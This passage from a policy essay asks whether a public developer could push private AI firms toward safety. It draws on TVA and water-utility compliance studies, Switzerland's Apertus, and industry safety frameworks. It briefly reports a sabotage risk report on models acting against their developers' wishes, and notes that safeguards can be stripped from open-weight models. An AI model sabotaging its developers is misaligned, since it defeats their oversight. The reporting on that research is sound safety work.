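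But a public firm's managers also answer to politicians, who may care more about low bills or local jobs. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, argue that obeying the rules costs these managers more than it costs private ones, and that breaking them costs less. In outline, a facility complies when

C + M < p × F + R

Here C is the cost of the equipment, M is the extra trouble of raising the money, p is the chance of a penalty, F is its size, and R is the loss of business and reputation. With invented figures, in millions of dollars, a private and a public plant might face these costs:

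| | Private plant | Public plant |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 5 | 5 |
| Trouble of raising the money | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Cost of complying** | **5.5** | **6.5** |
| Expected fine (30% or 20% chance of $10 million) | 3 | 2 |
| Lost business and reputation | 3 | 1 |
| **Cost of violating** | **6** | **3** |

The private plant, unlike the public one, buys the filter because a private utility can usually recover the cost through a routine rate case, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to approve higher charges. The public plant also has few competitors and no share price to protect.

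A publicly owned firm is less likely to be fined than a private one because regulators have less to gain from punishing it. When a regulator fines a public agency, the public that the regulator is supposed to protect pays the fine, and no regulator can close a town's only water supply. Public agencies also have political allies. The TVA lost a Supreme Court case in 1978 over an endangered fish that its Tellico Dam threatened, but Congress then let it finish the dam.

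Some public bodies are partly immune from lawsuits, so courts can put less pressure on them to be careful. The TVA has less protection than most federal agencies. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that people can sue it over its commercial activities much as they could sue a private company.

### Violations and penalties

Konisky and Teodoro tested their theory on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act, using records from 2000 to 2011. They also studied 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the water utilities. The estimates allow for each facility's size, state and past violations, and for local incomes, poverty and unemployment:

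| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules in a given year | 9% more likely |
| Serious, often persistent, air violations | 20% more likely |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report the results | 29% more |
| A fine after breaking air pollution rules | About 20% less likely |
| Formal action after breaking water rules | 3 percentage points less likely, but this could be chance |

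The differences are small in absolute terms. Among a hundred public power plants and hospitals, about one more would break the air rules in a given year than among a hundred private ones. A public water utility would have one more health violation than a private one every fifty years.

The evidence on punishment is also weaker than the evidence on violations. Public plants and hospitals were less likely to pay a fine, but almost as likely as private ones to receive some sanction, such as a warning or an order. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other type of facility that federal regulators track under the air law, the difference in violations was no longer statistically significant. They think the reason is that the larger group mixes very different kinds of facility.

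Ownership may not cause the remaining differences. Public hospitals and utilities sometimes serve people no private company wants as customers, and some towns draw their water from dirtier rivers than others do.

### Studies that disagree

Studies of drinking water disagree about whether public ownership makes a system safer. Wallsten and Kosec (2006), in *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition*, covered every community water system in the country from 1997 to 2003 and found that ownership generally made no difference to compliance. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the detailed results include several differences, broadly in line with their own findings. But *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?* covers 52,011 systems in the same four years that Konisky and Teodoro studied, and finds that private systems did worse. At least nine in ten of those 52,011 systems must have served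 fewer than 10,000 people, so private ownership may work badly mainly in small places.

Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, used more than two million violation records. Publicly owned water systems had more violations than private ones for contamination and poor treatment, but fewer for failing to test and report. The two results may be connected, because a system that skips a test can't find contamination. The records include many private systems that never submitted a required sample. A missed test also costs less to fix than dirty water, and states issued formal orders for only 4 per cent of testing and reporting violations, against 9 per cent of contamination violations. The firm that looks hardest for faults may therefore have the worst record, which is a serious problem for comparing firms on safety.

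Sorensen Montoya has the best evidence on the effect of a change of owner, because she followed town water systems that private companies bought in four states and compared them with similar systems that stayed public. After a sale, systems had 1.4 fewer violations, a large fall given a sample average of 1.17. She also used laboratory results, which don't depend on the legal limit. An index of regulated contaminants fell by 20 per cent, and an index of contaminants that pose an immediate danger fell by 30 per cent.

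But the buyers were often large companies with more experts than a small town could employ. State commissions also let them earn a return on their investment in pipes and treatment plants, so they had a reason to spend. Customers may have paid for the improvement, since private systems tend to charge more. A public system with the same staff and money might have done as well. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky calls privatisation one possible solution and also suggests stronger incentives and more help for public agencies.

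The economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson challenge the idea that punishment works poorly on public bodies. The Institute for Policy & Social Research's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises their work on 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities that discharged wastewater in six states between 1997 and 2016. Government facilities committed fewer violations after regulators took action against them, but the economists found no clear effect on private facilities.

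Town sewage works broke discharge limits more often than private facilities, but other government facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, broke them less often. Sewage works have little control over what their customers send them, so the comparison with private plants is hardly fair. Regulators also took action against sewage works more often than against private facilities, the opposite of what Konisky and Teodoro's theory predicts.

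### The TVA's accidents

In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the TVA's Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the foam around some electrical cables. The fire burned for hours and disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment for one reactor. Ten years later, the TVA shut down all five of its working reactors because of safety problems. It needed approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, to start them again, and none restarted before 1988.

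Private operators were not necessarily safer. The worst accident at an American commercial reactor happened at a privately owned plant, Three Mile Island, in 1979. But public ownership did not make the TVA careful enough, and the TVA had to satisfy an outside regulator that could keep its reactors closed.

In 2008 an earth dike failed at the TVA's Kingston coal plant in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of toxic ash sludge into the Emory River. The clean-up cost over $1 billion. According to Welton and colleagues, the TVA's contractor failed to protect its 900 clean-up workers and would not let them wear dust masks, and the TVA reportedly knew and helped to cover it up. Two hundred workers sued the contractor, which settled in 2023 after a jury found in their favour. By then nearly sixty workers had died of related diseases, including lung cancer and leukaemia.

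### Fighting the rules

The TVA has also resisted pollution rules. In the 1970s the EPA had to bring a series of enforcement actions before the TVA would fit its coal plants with scrubbers, which clean the smoke. The TVA argued that scrubbers cost too much for the benefit. A public firm that had fitted them early could have given the EPA evidence for requiring them everywhere.

Tait (2026) reported in *TVA helped build a utility coalition that opposed pollution rules* that four TVA employees had helped the law firm McGuireWoods create PGen, a coalition of utilities that opposes EPA air pollution rules for power plants. The article, which draws on records, appeared on 4 December 2026 on the website of the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group that often criticises utilities. The employees' involvement doesn't establish that the TVA's board chose to oppose the rules. Still, a public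 firm puts little pressure on private utilities to match its standards if its staff are helping them fight stricter ones.

In September 2026, the TVA also lost a case over a new gas plant at Kingston. A federal court found that the TVA had committed billions of dollars to gas infrastructure there years before formally deciding to build the plant (Eggers, *TVA broke law in building Kingston gas plant, court ruling finds*, 2026). The court cancelled both the decision and the environmental review behind it, according to *Court Rules TVA's Decision to Build Kingston Gas Plant Broke Law* (2026), a statement by the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups that sued.

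Environmental groups have since accused the TVA of building its new gas plant at Kingston without the required air permit (Radmacher 2026, *Groups sue TVA over Clean Air Act violations at Kingston site*). *TVA faces lawsuit over Cumberland Fossil Plant operations* (Akers) describes a similar complaint about another new gas plant. Both complaints are so far only allegations.

### Cleaner than its neighbours but slow to change

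On carbon emissions, which harm people far beyond its customers, the TVA does better than the large private utilities in the region. But it has built much less solar power, as figures from Welton and colleagues show:

| Utility | Share of power from carbon-free sources | Solar watts per customer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| TVA | 53% | 200 |
| Dominion (solar for South Carolina only) | 39% | 1,531 |
| Duke (solar for three subsidiaries) | 38% | 781 to 1,710 |
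| Southern (solar for Georgia Power only) | 27% | 1,168 |
| NextEra (solar for Florida Power & Light only) | 23% | 815 |

The TVA's carbon-free share is for 2023, and the others come from a 2021 report. Most of the TVA's carbon-free power comes from old dams and from the nuclear programme that left it deep in debt. Its recent record on saving energy is poor. According to a 2023 analysis, its efficiency programmes saved 0.01 per cent of annual sales, against 0.19 per cent for utilities in the south-east and 0.68 per cent nationally. It has since promised to spend $1.5 billion on such programmes and on managing demand.

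Welton and colleagues blame how Congress has redesigned the TVA over the years. A private utility answers to shareholders and usually to a state commission, but the TVA answers to neither. In 2005 Congress replaced its three full-time directors with nine part-time ones and a chief executive. The directors get almost all their information from the chief executive's staff, and every chief executive since then has come from a career at private utilities. Until recently the chief executive's bonus depended partly on how reliably the coal, gas and nuclear plants ran, which did not reward adding solar power or batteries.

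The TVA's planning is less open than that of many private utilities. A private utility typically has to defend its long-term plan before a state commission, where outsiders can demand documents and present evidence. The TVA takes written comments and consults an invited group whose discussions are confidential. Outsiders who want its planning documents must file a freedom-of-information request.

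Presidents have found the TVA hard to steer. Joe Biden wanted all American electricity to be clean by 2035, but the TVA planned one of the country's largest expansions of gas power. Its long-term plan, completed in August 2026, also calls for more gas plants, partly to supply data centres. *Years in the making, TVA's long-term energy plan misses the mark* (Barnes 2026), written for the campaign group Appalachian Voices, argues that politics and industry influenced the plan more than household customers did.

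### Designing a public firm to lead on safety

A public firm is more likely to lead on safety if its founding law ranks safety above its other goals. The TVA Act lets the board choose between low rates and other goals, such as flood control. Even a stated priority may have little force if it is vague. A household customer cited the Act's preference for homes and farms when suing over price changes that had allegedly moved nearly half a billion dollars in costs from industry to consumers. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that the Act gave judges too little guidance to review the TVA's rates. A safety mandate would need to be more exact, for example by naming the tests a product must pass before release.

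The firm also needs a regulator that is independent of the officials who run it. Earnhart and Jacobson's results suggest that ordinary enforcement can work on public bodies, but managers may pass a fine on to customers through higher bills. A regulator's order to stop an unsafe operation is harder to pass on, but it has to come early enough to be effective. The court ruled on the Kingston gas plant only after the TVA had started building it.

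Published records should list the tests a firm ran and the faults it found, as well as its violations. Otherwise a firm that tests thoroughly will look more dangerous than one that doesn't test at all. Independent inspectors could take some of the samples. Wallsten and Kosec also found fewer violations where customers or regulators had more water systems to compare. Good records might therefore improve both the public firm and its rivals, though other differences between those places could explain the finding.

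Finally, safety work needs money that doesn't depend on sales. In the late 1970s the TVA's chairman, David Freeman, tried to make it a national laboratory for solar power and energy saving. Rates were rising, mainly because of the nuclear programme, but local distributors blamed his conservation schemes, and the idea never took hold. In 1999 Congress stopped paying for the TVA's work on rivers, land and economic development. Spending on that work fell from about $141 million a year to $65 million in 2010, and has since recovered only to about $75 million.

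Outside funding can make a utility safer without changing its owner. In *Water Works*, Keiser, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) found that federal loans to water systems reduced pollution and lowered death rates among older Americans. They estimate that such loans could remove all pollution above health standards for $46 per person a year.

A public AI developer funded entirely by sales would have to pay for safety tests out of its revenue, and it would lose revenue if it delayed a model that failed them. Government funding also carries political risks. In the 1950s Congress, under pressure from private utilities, refused to pay for new TVA power plants. A grant fixed for several years could protect the safety budget from both falling sales and annual political fights, while customers paid for everything else.

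## Publicly owned AI developers, existing and proposed

Several governments already fund their own AI models, which lag well behind the best private ones. Since 2023, lawyers, economists and computer scientists have proposed much larger public developers. Most expect private companies to change their prices, quality or access in response, but few explain how a public developer would make private developers safer.

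### What the proposals expect of private companies

*An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) defines public AI as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. It could be a public chatbot, a national agency like a health service, or a library-like organisation that helps people use a range of models. The library-like organisation might not train its own models, because some public services could run on private or open-source ones.

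Vincent and colleagues expect a public service to set a "floor", a basic level of service that would make it harder for a dominant company to abuse its position. This works only if people would use the public service, and they warn that a public model has to be competitive or risk irrelevance. They also expect officials who have built a model to be better at regulating companies that build them, a benefit that doesn't depend on the public service having customers. If a company said that a safety test would take six months, officials who had run the same test could judge whether that was true.

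The security technologist Bruce Schneier makes a stronger claim in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, an essay on his blog. He wants the American government to fund models and offer them as a public service, which would set an "implicit standard" for price, quality and ethical development practices that private services would have to surpass. His examples of ethical questions include the use of copyrighted works in training and the licensing of AI for policing and medicine. Competition could plausibly enforce the standard on price, but it is less clear why a company would have to match the public model's treatment of copyright, since a customer who wants a good answer gains little if the developer has paid authors for the books it used.

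In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Pascal propose that the United States own data centres, train its own models and hire the people to run them. They argue that because the government is a large customer, contractors would have to charge less and deliver on time if agencies could do the work themselves. This would hold even if the government never sold its model to the public. Companies that sell mainly to businesses and households would face less pressure.

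Sitaraman and Pascal would also regulate private AI companies like utilities. For example, the government could stop a company that rents out computing power from developing its own models, so that it would have no reason to favour them over its customers' models. Such rules would affect private companies more directly than a public model would.

They expect the government to do much of the safety work itself. They call AI safety a public good in which private companies invest too little, and argue that government researchers need their own frontier models to study. They would also prefer that public employees in a classified facility be the first to encounter a dangerous new system, because a company has financial reasons to release it early. But a private company could still release a similar system while the government was testing its own.

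### An Airbus for AI and an allied project

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about countries that depend on American and Chinese companies. It proposes that "middle powers" such as Canada, Germany and Japan pool their efforts in a Public AI Company, much as European governments created Airbus to compete with Boeing. The members would share the expensive first stage of training. A company or laboratory in each country would then adapt the model to local languages and offer it there. Some members could be private companies, such as France's Mistral, so the Public AI Company might be only partly public.

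The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* also stresses sovereignty and greater influence over how the world governs AI.

An appendix to *Airbus for AI* suggests that a country could run its member as a regulated utility, using the kind of yardstick Shleifer described. A commission would compare the utility's cost of producing text with the costs of similar utilities, and reward it if its costs were lower. The commission would also require independent safety audits, funded by a small levy on revenue. But these rules would apply to the public utilities, not to private developers such as OpenAI.

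Setting a fair price would be hard because AI models go out of date quickly. The appendix suggests letting a utility recover its investment over two or three years. Suppose a model costs $600 million and investors earn 6 per cent a year on whatever they have not yet recovered. If customers repay the cost over three years, they owe $236 million in the first year. If they repay it over fifty years, the repayment period for Boulder Dam, they owe $48 million in the first year. An error of a year or two in a model's expected life would distort the price far more than the same error for a dam.

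In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He uses his own judgement to rank private, national and allied projects on seven criteria, and puts the allied project first on safety and last on feasibility. He thinks it would be safer because its clear lead over rivals would reduce the need to hurry, and because several governments would be involved in its decisions.

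The partnership would begin with a pilot project that would train one frontier model and could also demonstrate strict testing before, during and after training. At this stage it would work with private developers instead of competing with them. If the pilot succeeded, chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Private developers would then have to join it or train smaller models. Companies that joined would work under its safety rules, but few independent frontier developers would be left to compare with the public project.

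### Switzerland's Apertus

Apertus is the clearest example of a model from a public developer. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released the first version in September 2025 and Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), version 1.5 accepts images as well as text and can reason before it answers. It can also take in about 262,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, four times as many as before.

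Apertus is small by the standards of the leading private developers. A common estimate of the number of computing operations needed to train a model is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The larger Apertus model learned from 15 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Apertus 70B 2509*, and version 1.5 added 2 trillion. That makes about 7 × 10^24 operations, a little over a third of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It is also only 7 per cent of the threshold in California's law, so this model would not make the Swiss team a frontier developer.

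The purpose of the Swiss project Apertus is to give organisations a transparent model that they can build on. When CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus was not about competing with private companies' frontier models.

A manager at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out (Ibrahim 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). The developers' own tests showed it well behind publicly downloadable models of similar size, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. On its page for Apertus 70B Instruct, Artificial Analysis gives the 2025 version no score on its general intelligence index because it found no public service through which to test the model.

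Apertus 1.5 has narrowed the gap with commercial models. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tried it in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. It followed instructions better than the first version and was more likely to decline a question when it lacked the information. But it was still worse than commercial models at giving answers fully supported by the sources, which Liip considers most important. Liip has not yet used Apertus in work for clients.

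Translation is one of Apertus's strengths. About 40 per cent of its training data is in languages other than English, compared with an estimated 10 per cent for current models generally. The canton of Ticino is moving its automated translation of official documents to Apertus. Its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages, which the canton can translate without sending them to a commercial provider. In translation, a public model competes with private services on privacy as well as quality, even though it is far from the frontier.

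It is harder to say how many people use Apertus. Users had downloaded it more than four million times by September 2026, but one person can download a model repeatedly and never use it. The project's community manager knew of at least 70 organisations or projects that had used it. By comparison, *Airbus for AI* estimates that ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world market for consumer chatbots in July 2025.

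### Openness as a safety practice

The Swiss developers publish the model's weights (the final values of its parameters), training data, code and a charter of the values it should follow, so outsiders can check much more than with most private models. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) scored the developers' public summary of the training data 87 out of 100 for transparency, but scored its general information section only 48 for clarity.

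Apertus's openness is a useful example for private developers, many of which keep their training data secret. But it doesn't show how to hold back a dangerous model, because anyone can download Apertus and change it, including its safeguards, and the developers can't take it back. The risk is limited while the model is well behind the frontier. A more capable public developer would have to choose between publishing everything and keeping control over who used its model.

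In the position paper *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that open models are often less safe than closed ones. Volunteers and poorly funded organisations often can't sustain the work of testing a model for dangerous behaviour and watching for harm after release. Tan, Vincent and colleagues want governments to provide steady funding for this work. Vincent and colleagues had earlier accepted that full transparency could conflict with safety for some models, and suggested public auditing instead.

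### Other public models and the money behind them

Sweden, Spain, Singapore and other countries have also funded models, often to serve languages that large companies neglect. European researchers have trained many of their models with grants of time on public supercomputers. Tan, Vincent and colleagues report that this spread computing power across so many projects that none had enough to train a frontier model. Newer projects, such as EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM, cover many languages in one model.

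The United States had made less progress when Sitaraman and Pascal reviewed its efforts in 2024. A pilot programme gave researchers access to computing power, but relied on private companies for much of it. The Department of Energy had requested $455 million for an AI initiative that would probably also depend on private infrastructure.

Many governments have preferred to support local companies. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha had formed a partnership as part of a wider push for "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a country does not have to get from the United States or China. Current AI, which began with $400 million, has public backing but is a nonprofit that no government owns.

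These sums are small beside what private developers can raise:

| | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Computing for the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model | $9 million |
| A new public model, as described in *Airbus for AI* | $30 million |
| Current AI's initial funding | $400 million |
| A new public data centre | $500 million |
| One leading frontier model in 2025 | $2 billion |
| Public AI infrastructure commitments in the G7 countries, 2024–25 | $18 billion |
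| Anthropic's share offering, November 2026 | $81 billion |

The Apertus figure assumes 6 million hours of processor time at $1.50 an hour, the price *Airbus for AI* uses for its own pilot project. It leaves out salaries and failed experiments. The Anthropic figure comes from the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A share offering pays for several years of staff, research and computing, so it isn't comparable with the cost of one model. Even so, Anthropic raised more than four times as much in a single offering as seven governments had committed over two years.

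### Buying a stake in a private developer

A government could also buy part of a leading AI company instead of building a rival. In mid-2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each discussed a public stake in private AI companies. In a 2021 interview quoted in *Airbus for AI*, Altman said that OpenAI had sought public money before it turned to investors but had found no interest. He thought that in a country that worked better, OpenAI's work would be a public project.

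Buying shares at the market price would be expensive for a government. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. A 10 per cent stake would have cost about $175 billion, nearly ten times the G7 countries' commitments to public AI infrastructure. If every share carried one vote, that stake would have given the government a tenth of the votes. A government might pay less if it accepted shares in return for contracts or subsidies.

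A stake would also give the government a financial reason to oppose delaying a risky model. If holding one back for six months cost a company $20 billion in profit, a government with 10 per cent of the shares would lose $2 billion. A wholly public developer would also lose money by waiting, but its founding law could require it to put safety first, whereas a private company's directors have other shareholders to satisfy.

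The rights attached to a government's shares matter more for safety than the number of shares. Some governments hold a "golden share" in a company, which lets them veto certain decisions without owning much of it. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government block the release of a dangerous model. The veto would apply only to that company, so its rivals could still release similar models unless the government could veto those releases too.

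Public support without such rights can be easy to lose. Finland's Silo AI used publicly funded supercomputers, and in 2024 the American chipmaker AMD agreed to buy it for $665 million. If the Finnish state had owned 10 per cent, it would have received $66.5 million from the sale but could not have blocked it with its votes.

### Whether a government could build a frontier model

Critics doubt that a government could pay for a frontier developer, hire the right people and move fast enough, and some consider a public developer redundant because private companies already lead. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that it would work on problems private companies neglect, such as safety and national security. They also cite the atomic bomb, the Moon landings, the internet and the rapid development of Covid-19 vaccines as evidence that the American government can achieve difficult technical goals when the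 need is urgent.

These examples are good evidence that a government can pay for and direct such work, but weaker evidence that it could run a developer that kept up with private rivals. The atomic bomb project had no commercial competitor, private contractors built the Moon rockets, and private companies made the vaccines. The examples therefore support Belfield's public-private partnership better than a developer staffed and run entirely by the government.

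By his own account, a partnership might also start slowly. Other buyers would have ordered the current generation of chips while its members were negotiating, so the partnership would have to commit to buying the next. The F-35 fighter programme, his main model for sharing costs among allies, is notorious for delays and overspending. Belfield still prefers a partnership to nationalisation, because buying the leading companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would provoke strong legal and political opposition.

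Security measures could slow a public developer further. To protect a powerful model from foreign spies, staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones, pass intrusive background checks and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. Belfield expects such conditions to slow AI companies' research and make it much harder for them to recruit and keep staff. A public developer would face the same problems and would probably offer lower salaries.

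Tan and colleagues accept that national laboratories have struggled to turn research into products that people want. To address this, they propose in *Airbus for AI* to start with two laboratories and a team of ten, who would spend three months adapting existing open models, with computing costs of about $150,000. This would be a cheap way to find out whether the laboratories could work together and whether anyone wanted the result, but it would provide little evidence of whether they could train a frontier model. If four countries each contributed $500 million, they could pay for one leading model at the 2025 price, but would have nothing left to replace it when it went out of date.

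Politics could also make the product worse. Each member government would want work for its own companies, as happened in other European projects. *Airbus for AI* therefore recommends against permanent national quotas and calls for a planned shutdown if the company misses its targets. Governments may find it hard to follow either recommendation once voters' jobs depend on the project.

Whether a public AI developer is feasible depends on its purpose. Apertus shows that a small country can build a model good enough to translate official documents. Taking customers from the leading private developers would require far more money and a product that kept improving. A public laboratory that mainly tested precautions and published their costs might need less money, but its results would be less convincing if its models were several years old.

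### Government control

Some people object to a powerful public developer, even if a government could build one, because officials could use it to watch citizens or to influence what a popular chatbot tells them about politics. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the American government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected personal data in bulk. They want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for any public AI system.

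They also argue that private control has its own dangers. Elon Musk withheld his company's Starlink satellite service to prevent a Ukrainian attack, and so affected the course of a war in which the American government had its own policy. Courts, Congress and journalists can at least question public officials. Vincent and colleagues add that citizens could influence a public model through hearings or votes, though their influence would depend on their country's government.

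This reply works best for a public developer alongside private ones, because people who distrusted either the government's model or the companies' could use the other. It is weaker for the later stages of Belfield's plan, which could reduce the number of Western frontier projects from about four to one. He recognises this concentration of power as a danger, and ranks a purely national project as the most prone to misuse. Allies would make misuse harder because they could object or withdraw. But he expects the American government to consult them and make the final decisions itself, which would limit this protection.

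Open publication is another safeguard against government abuse. If a government trained its model to favour the ruling party, outsiders could look for evidence in the published data and run an earlier version on their own computers. Outsiders can already do both with Apertus. But open publication would also let criminals run a dangerous model without supervision, so it becomes riskier as the public developer approaches the frontier.

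## Whether private AI developers would have to match a public one

No government has tried owning one frontier AI developer and telling it to put safety first while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developers stay outside its control. But Anthropic has spent years on a private version of this strategy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls it a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI responsibly and this raises the standard for the whole industry. He defended the strategy in an October 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and added that it works far better when the careful company is at the frontier. Anthropic has to make a profit and a public developer might not, but the responses of Anthropic's rivals are the closest evidence there is of how private developers would respond to a public one.

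### Whether buyers reward safety

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese AI. In November 2026 their Republican chairmen reported that businesses from start-ups to the largest corporations were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The businesses were drawn by low prices, easy customisation and near-frontier performance, a combination that no American open-weight model offered. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

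The chairmen compare this with the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

The report doesn't establish that buyers ignore security. Airbnb ran its Qwen models on servers in the United States, which the committees accept greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. The company also said its AI work relied overwhelmingly on American models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. The committees chose these companies because they used Chinese models, so the investigation doesn't show how many others refused to use them.

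Airbnb's protection of its customers' data suggests that buyers deal with risks to their own customers. The other dangers that worry the chairmen, such as national dependence on Chinese technology and hacking tools that anyone can download, fall mostly on other people, and no single buyer could prevent them.

Some faults affect buyers directly, such as guessing at facts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting ignorance, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. If most buyers insisted on a model that admits ignorance, developers would have a strong reason to lower this rate.

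But the rate can mislead, because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 60 per cent of the rest gives 12 wrong answers, the same number as a model that answers 50 correctly and guesses on 24 per cent of the rest. A buyer might reasonably prefer the first. The rate also doesn't measure who buys which model or why, and it covers factual errors, not the catastrophic harms that safety laws address.

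The spread of Chinese models suggests that a public developer might win more customers with a low price than with a reputation for care. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House chairmen's recommendations include a national effort to build American open-weight models, which a public developer could carry out. Companies that now choose Qwen because it is cheap might switch to a cheap public model, and they would get its precautions too. Private developers would then have to match the price, but they could leave out the precautions. The public model's own customers might also remove them, since the chairmen say that a user can strip the safeguards from the newest open-weight model of the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

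### What developers have copied from each other

Companies have copied some of each other's precautions without much pressure from customers. Anthropic published the first written safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had done so by early 2025.

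The frameworks share a design. A company names the dangerous abilities it will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level. But the levels differ between companies, and each company decides for itself whether its model has reached them. A company could therefore copy the design without accepting any particular test or delay.

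Governments also encouraged this. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and it co-hosted the Seoul meeting with South Korea. Other companies may have adopted Anthropic's design because officials gave them a reason to. A government that owned an AI developer could provide both the design and the reason to adopt it.

Outside review of a company's risks spread faster, going from one company's trial to a joint pledge in about a year. In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on the danger of its models acting against their developers' wishes, together with a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). By March 2026 Google, Meta and OpenAI had joined Anthropic in a wider assessment, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March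 2026)* (2026). Later that year a government was again involved, when companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The reviews may also improve what companies publish. Anthropic sent METR a revised version of one report less than three weeks after the original (METR 2026).

Companies have also adopted similar ways to relax their standards. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because its own models would then add little to the risk. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it would not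 meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

Such a clause lets the least careful serious competitor lower the standard for everyone else. Even if three of a company's four rivals are careful, a careless fourth can trigger it. A careful public developer wouldn't trigger the clause, but it couldn't stop another company from triggering it.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped from version 3 of its policy the promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Time reported that Anthropic did promise in the new version to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts. It also promised to delay if its leaders believed both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

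A public yardstick needs private developers to promise to match competitors, since the public developer would be one of them. But Anthropic decides what counts as matching and can rewrite the policy again. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whom Amodei was answering in October, criticised the company for abandoning its earlier commitment. He also objected that a separate compliance framework has no binding rules for models used inside the company. Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

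### Turning an example into a legal duty

The law could force companies to follow a public example. A court can do this after an accident, as Learned Hand did with the tugboats' radios. Newer AI laws could do it in advance, although most require companies to disclose their precautions rather than to take particular ones.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework explaining how they incorporate national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If a federal standards agency turned a public developer's test into a national standard, every large developer would have to explain how it dealt with that standard, and everyone could see a vague answer. The law would not clearly require developers to run the test. California can fine a company up to $1 million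 per violation, such as breaking its own framework, but that is very little compared with the cost of delaying a model.

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version barred companies from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A public developer's records would have been valuable under that rule, because what one developer has achieved is good evidence of what is reasonable for another. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law much closer to California's.

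The European Union comes closest to requiring AI developers to adopt practices that have been shown to be feasible. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act. Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but they still have to obey the Act. The code calls for model testing that is at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice. If a public developer showed that a new test worked, the test might meet that definition before most companies used it. American regulators can similarly base pollution limits on the single best plant in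 an industry.

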